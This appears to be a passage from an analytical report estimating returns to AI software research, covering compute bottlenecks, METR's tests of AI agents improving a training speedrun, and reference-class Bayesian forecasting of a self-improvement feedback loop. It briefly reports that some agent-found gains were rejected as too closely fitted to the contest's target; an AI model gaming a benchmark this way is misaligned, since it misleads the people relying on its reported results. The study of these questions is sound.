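Both figures are unreliable. The first is based on little more than one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range. The second is calculated as if research began when the contest did, and cumulative effort gives the right r only under steady growth.

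A clearer difference between software and chips than software's youth is how unevenly software has progressed. The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency doublings that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Without it, efficiency would have grown by about 23% a year instead of 109%, and r would have been less than a third as high. Youth alone doesn't set software apart, because the integrated circuit was little more than a decade old in 1971, and r for chips averaged about 5 over the next 43 years.

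A historical estimate of r for software therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes a rare discovery. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought another gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. That gain came after the period they studied, so the Transformer was not the last large discovery, but two cases are too few to show whether such discoveries are becoming rarer.

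Algorithms outside AI have also improved unevenly. In a 2021 survey, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found that around half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while a small minority had improved enormously. Some algorithms stop improving because they already use the fewest steps that mathematics allows. This limits AI developers less, because they can switch to a different kind of algorithm, as they did when they replaced the LSTM with the transformer.

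### When computing runs short

The better extra thinking can replace experiments, the less a fixed stock of chips would slow AI researchers. Researchers with more time might design better experiments, choose among them more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and consider three cases in which AI can do all the research:

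- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough that progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, each doubling of labour still speeds up research, but by less. Progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling, however many AI systems do research. Sustained acceleration then requires a negative β, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier.

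In the third case, even the r of 5 for chips would not be enough. Tadepalli acknowledges that computing for experiments could limit progress in this way, but leaves this limit out of the model.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two approaches. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that it can replace labour. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58. But the largest models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share on computing, which suggests that labour can't replace these experiments. On this basis, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is not statistically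 different from zero.

The data can't settle the question, because they consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that experiments always used a third as much computing as training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments.

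#### How much r could fall

In the intermediate case, where σ equals 1, the result depends heavily on computing's weight in research. Spending shares suggest a weight of about two thirds, while Davidson and Houlden assume a half. They also report that AI researchers estimated in interviews that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing. That implies a weight of 0.22, since 10^(−0.22) is about 0.6. The table applies these weights to the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, with λ set to 1.

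| Source of the weight | Computing's weight | r while computing grows | r with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Researchers' own guesses | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

None of the values for fixed chips reaches 1. But they are based on gains in training efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden think each doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour. Doubling the last column to account for this puts the second row slightly above 1 and the third well above it, while the first stays below. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the second and third rows exceed 1 even without this conversion.

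The speedrun contributors METR interviewed were not much limited by compute. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But their model trains in under two minutes, so their experience is weak evidence about research that needs frontier-sized experiments.

A shortage of equipment would slow research in any sector. Plant breeders would make less progress if they could never use more land, as would chip engineers if they could never buy new machines. AI software is more vulnerable because computing makes up a large share of its research costs. If equipment took a third of the budget instead of two thirds, holding its quantity fixed would lower r by a third instead of two thirds.

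### What AI-run research shows so far

AI agents can already improve well-studied software, but each model's returns fall quickly. Cunningham and Shetty compare agents to robots that can pick only the low apples on a tree. If an agent can find a fifth of the remaining improvements, it may find them faster and more cheaply than people would, but running it for longer can't find the rest. People then continue from the improved software until a stronger model can find more.

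Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones, which together reduced training time by about 11%. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the software for training Gemini models by 23%. Most such improvements have been routine changes that people had missed, such as better settings or faster library calls.

METR tested this on the speedrun with six models available by July 2026, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. The two weakest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that METR could confirm when it repeated the measurements. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of those gains, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's target.

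At the recent human rate of $2,500 per 1%, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human figure leaves out computing costs, which made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. The agents may also have started with fewer easy improvements left, because some earlier records came from AI.

Returns in this test rose with each generation of models but fell as spending increased. The newer models kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain. The law of motion can't describe this pattern well because it represents a technology by a single number and leaves out which improvements a given model can still find. The software feedback loop would depend on whether each new model can find enough further improvements to make the next model an even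 larger advance.

Evidence from the whole field is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two before. The speedup came in about April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and before AI agents did much research, so it is not evidence that AI-run research has high returns. More recently, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. Estimates of r that count this computing will fall unless efficiency eventually grows faster as a result.

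Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more training efficiency. With an r of 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Leading Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come from the last 8 points, for instance, each would have added about 19%.

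## How far should the sector estimates move a forecast for software?

Direct estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so a modeler may also want to consider evidence from other technologies. What that evidence adds depends heavily on which technologies the modeler compares with software.

### What each sector would imply

Suppose AI takes over all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of software takes one month. With λ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to values of β from Bloom and colleagues.

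| Source of β | β | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | First five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistor density | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 2.2 months |
| Firms, sales | 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 5.8 months |
| American farming, TFP | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 4 years |
| American economy, 2020 article | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18 | 37 years |
| American economy, 2017 working paper | 3.4 | 5.3 | 28 | 80 years |
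| Corn, seeds and crop protection | 4.5 | 11 | 128 | 1,500 years |

Five doublings take about nine weeks with the β for chips, and decades with either β for the economy. Even the small revision from 3.4 to 3.1 between the two versions of the paper cuts the total from 80 years to 37. The lower rows show how quickly progress would slow in a loop with a high β, but they are not realistic forecasts, since people would build more chips long before the fifth doubling.

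A lower λ brings the rows closer together without moving any of them across the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and the same values of r, the second doubling takes 2.1 months for the economy (using the 2020 value) and 0.76 months for chips.

### Choosing a reference class

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes how to adjust a forecast using a reference class, the set of past cases behind a starting estimate. The forecaster chooses a class, estimates how outcomes vary within it, and makes a separate estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes. The worse they predict, the further the forecaster moves the estimate toward the class average. In the paper's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is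 about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky note that a broad class gives a better picture of how outcomes vary but may include cases too different to be informative, while a narrow class may have too few cases. For software, a broad class includes sectors as different as corn, and narrowing it to similar sectors may leave only computer chips.

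They also suggest redefining the quantity so that unlike cases become comparable. For example, development projects in different industries have very different costs, but a forecaster can compare how far each one exceeded its budget. Similarly, using r instead of yearly growth makes corn and chips more comparable.

The sectors can serve as a reference class for software even if no technology has ever done its own research. The modeler uses them only to judge how quickly software gets harder to improve, and there is a record of how quickly other technologies did. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, but they also warn that detailed knowledge of a case makes it seem more unusual than it is. That may apply to people who study AI software closely.

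Statisticians have no formula for how closely comparison cases should match the case being predicted. Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, find no consensus on the question and think the answer must differ from problem to problem. They give the example of a doctor predicting how a patient will respond to treatment. If the doctor uses everyone in a clinical trial, the data include people quite unlike the patient, but if the doctor uses only exact matches, almost nobody is left.

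Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. More data of the usual kind might not help either, because the r of AI software is an individual case. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

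### A worked example

The calculation below illustrates how much the sectors could matter. It is not an estimate of r for AI.

One way to combine the estimates is to weight four domains equally: the American economy (r of about 0.3), chips (5), crops (0.2) and firms (0.9). Because r is a ratio, it makes sense to average the logarithms, so that 5 and 0.2 are equally far from 1. The natural logarithms are −1.20, 1.61, −1.61 and −0.11. Their mean is −0.33, which corresponds to an r of 0.72, and their standard deviation is 1.44.

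The software estimate comes from image recognition, where Erdil and colleagues found an r of 1.4 with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. On a natural-log scale, the centre is 0.34 and the interval is 1.10 wide. If the errors on that scale follow a bell curve, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.33.

Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each centre by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation:

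combined ln r = (m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation for the sectors, and x and s are those for software. The sectors get a weight of 0.48 and the software estimate a weight of 9.0, or 95% of the total. The combined estimate of ln r is 0.30, so r is 1.35. Including the four sectors barely changes the estimate and lowers the chance that r exceeds 1 from 84% to 82%.

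#### How noisy is the software estimate?

The sector estimates matter so little in this example because it treats the software estimate as precise, which it is not. Epoch AI explains that the estimate for image recognition amounts to updating a vague starting belief on a single data point, an average rate of progress. The starting belief gave r a 90% interval of about 0.03 to 37, so that one observation narrowed the range a great deal. Erdil and colleagues warn that the resulting interval understates the uncertainty, because one observation can't show whether the model fits.

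The chess data show how large the error in a simple ratio of growth rates could be. The efficiency of the Stockfish program grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4. A full statistical fit to the detailed record gives 0.83, about a third as much. Image recognition has no detailed record to fit, and the published median of 1.44 is almost identical to the simple ratio of 1.45. If that ratio were too high by the same factor as the one for chess, r would be about 0.5.

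A factor of three is about 1.1 on the logarithmic scale, so it seems reasonable to widen the standard deviation of the software estimate from 0.33 to 1. This also allows for doubt about whether an estimate from image recognition applies to the most advanced AI systems. The software estimate's 90% interval then runs from about 0.3 to 7. Its weight falls to 1, or 67% of the total, and the combined logarithm falls to 0.12, which gives an r of 1.13. The combined estimate has a 90% interval from 0.3 to 4.4 and a 56% chance of exceeding 1. The widened software estimate alone would give a 63% chance.

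Epoch AI puts more weight on its chess estimate than on the others because the data are better. If we start from that estimate instead, with an r of 0.83 and the same standard deviation of 1, the combined value is 0.79 and the chance that r exceeds 1 drops below half, to 39%.

### With and without chips

The next table repeats the calculation for different reference classes, using the image-recognition estimate. A single case has no measurable spread, so the row for chips alone uses the standard deviation of 1.44 from the four domains.

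| Reference class | Centre | Standard deviation of ln r | Combined r, narrow software estimate | Chance that r > 1 | Combined r, widened software estimate | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.40 | 84% | 1.40 | 63% |
| All four domains | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 82% | 1.13 | 56% |
| Chips alone | 5.0 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 89% | 2.12 | 82% |
| All except chips | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 67% | 0.62 | 22% |

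With the widened estimate, the chance that r exceeds 1 ranges from 22% to 82%, depending on the choice of class. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes three weeks in the more favourable case and six or seven weeks in the less favourable one.

Removing chips has such a large effect partly because chips account for most of the spread. The estimates for the other three domains are fairly close together, so the formula gives them more weight. With their centre of 0.38 but the wider standard deviation of 1.44, the combined r would be 0.91 and the chance of exceeding 1 would be 46%.

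The choice of borrowed spread matters just as much for chips alone. A modeler convinced that software closely resembles chips might use a standard deviation of 0.5, which raises the combined r to 3.9 and makes an r below 1 very unlikely. That confidence would come entirely from the modeler's judgement, since one sector provides no evidence of how far software might differ from it.

### Four domains are very few

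The standard deviation of 1.44 is a rough estimate because it comes from only four values. If the logarithms of r follow a bell curve, those values are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.9 to 4.2. Across that range, the combined r goes from 0.97 to 1.35.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they pool a handful of clinical trials. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) criticizes a common method of predicting a new case because it treats the estimated spread as the true one, which works poorly when there are few studies. In the example, treating the spread as known gives a 90% range of 0.07 to 7.7 for a new technology's r. The standard small-sample correction widens the range to 0.02 to 32.

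Prior knowledge can partly make up for limited data. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends a mildly restrictive prior for the spread between groups when there are few of them. But *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) cautions that the exact form of the prior may then be crucial, and that there is no consensus on how to choose it. A modeler would have to decide in advance how much r is likely to vary between technologies.

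The four domains are also not a random sample, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies may not be representative. Medicine is left out because it has no value for r. The sample therefore lacks fields whose progress is hard to express as exponential growth, and those fields may well have low returns.

#### Who gets a vote

Giving every domain equal weight assumes that each is equally informative about software. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) calls this "uniformity of relevance" and explains that it breaks down when cases differ greatly. Someone who thinks chips are the closest match to software could give them half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other domains. The centre would then be 1.4, the same as the software estimate, so there would be no correction.

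Dividing the domains more finely also changes the result. If corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat each counted as a domain, using the estimates for seed research, the centre would fall to 0.41 and the combined r to 0.88. But the four crops don't provide four independent observations. According to their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues had data on private research only for all crops combined. They split these totals using each crop's share, which was known for only a few years and interpolated for the years between. An error in the totals would therefore affect all four crops. The broader domains overlap as well, since the American economy includes its farms, chip makers and listed firms.

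Estimates for individual sectors also changed as the research progressed. In an earlier conference draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that chip research had risen 75-fold and that research productivity had fallen by 10% a year, compared with 18-fold and 6.8% in the later version. At the same growth in density, the earlier figures imply an r of about 3.5 instead of 5.2. Using 3.5 in the example lowers the combined r from 1.13 to 1.05.

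### Different units and a different period

Moving the software estimate of 1.4 toward the sector estimate of 0.72 makes sense only if both measure the same thing, which they don't quite. Measuring chips by TFP instead of transistor density lowers the combined r from 1.13 to 0.99. Davidson and Houlden's conversion from training efficiency to research labour doubles the software estimate to 2.8, and there is no corresponding conversion for crops. This mismatch in measurement is a more serious weakness than the small number of domains, because adding more sectors would not remove it.

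The 56% is also the chance that r exceeded 1 while people did the research and their equipment kept improving, so it isn't the chance that a feedback loop would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 to bring software closer to other fields. On the economists' definition, their 1.7 becomes 3.4, and their range of uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on the logarithmic scale. Combining these figures with the four domains gives 2.6, or 1.3 on Davidson and Houlden's definition, which can be roughly compared with their 1.2. On the same definition, the result is 1.8 with chips alone and 0.7 without chips.

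The result for all four domains is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but their correction allows for software becoming harder to improve in future, while the Bayesian formula allows for error in today's estimate of r. A modeler could reasonably make both corrections if they base the future decline in r on evidence about software's own limits. Using the low r of other sectors to justify both would count the same evidence twice.
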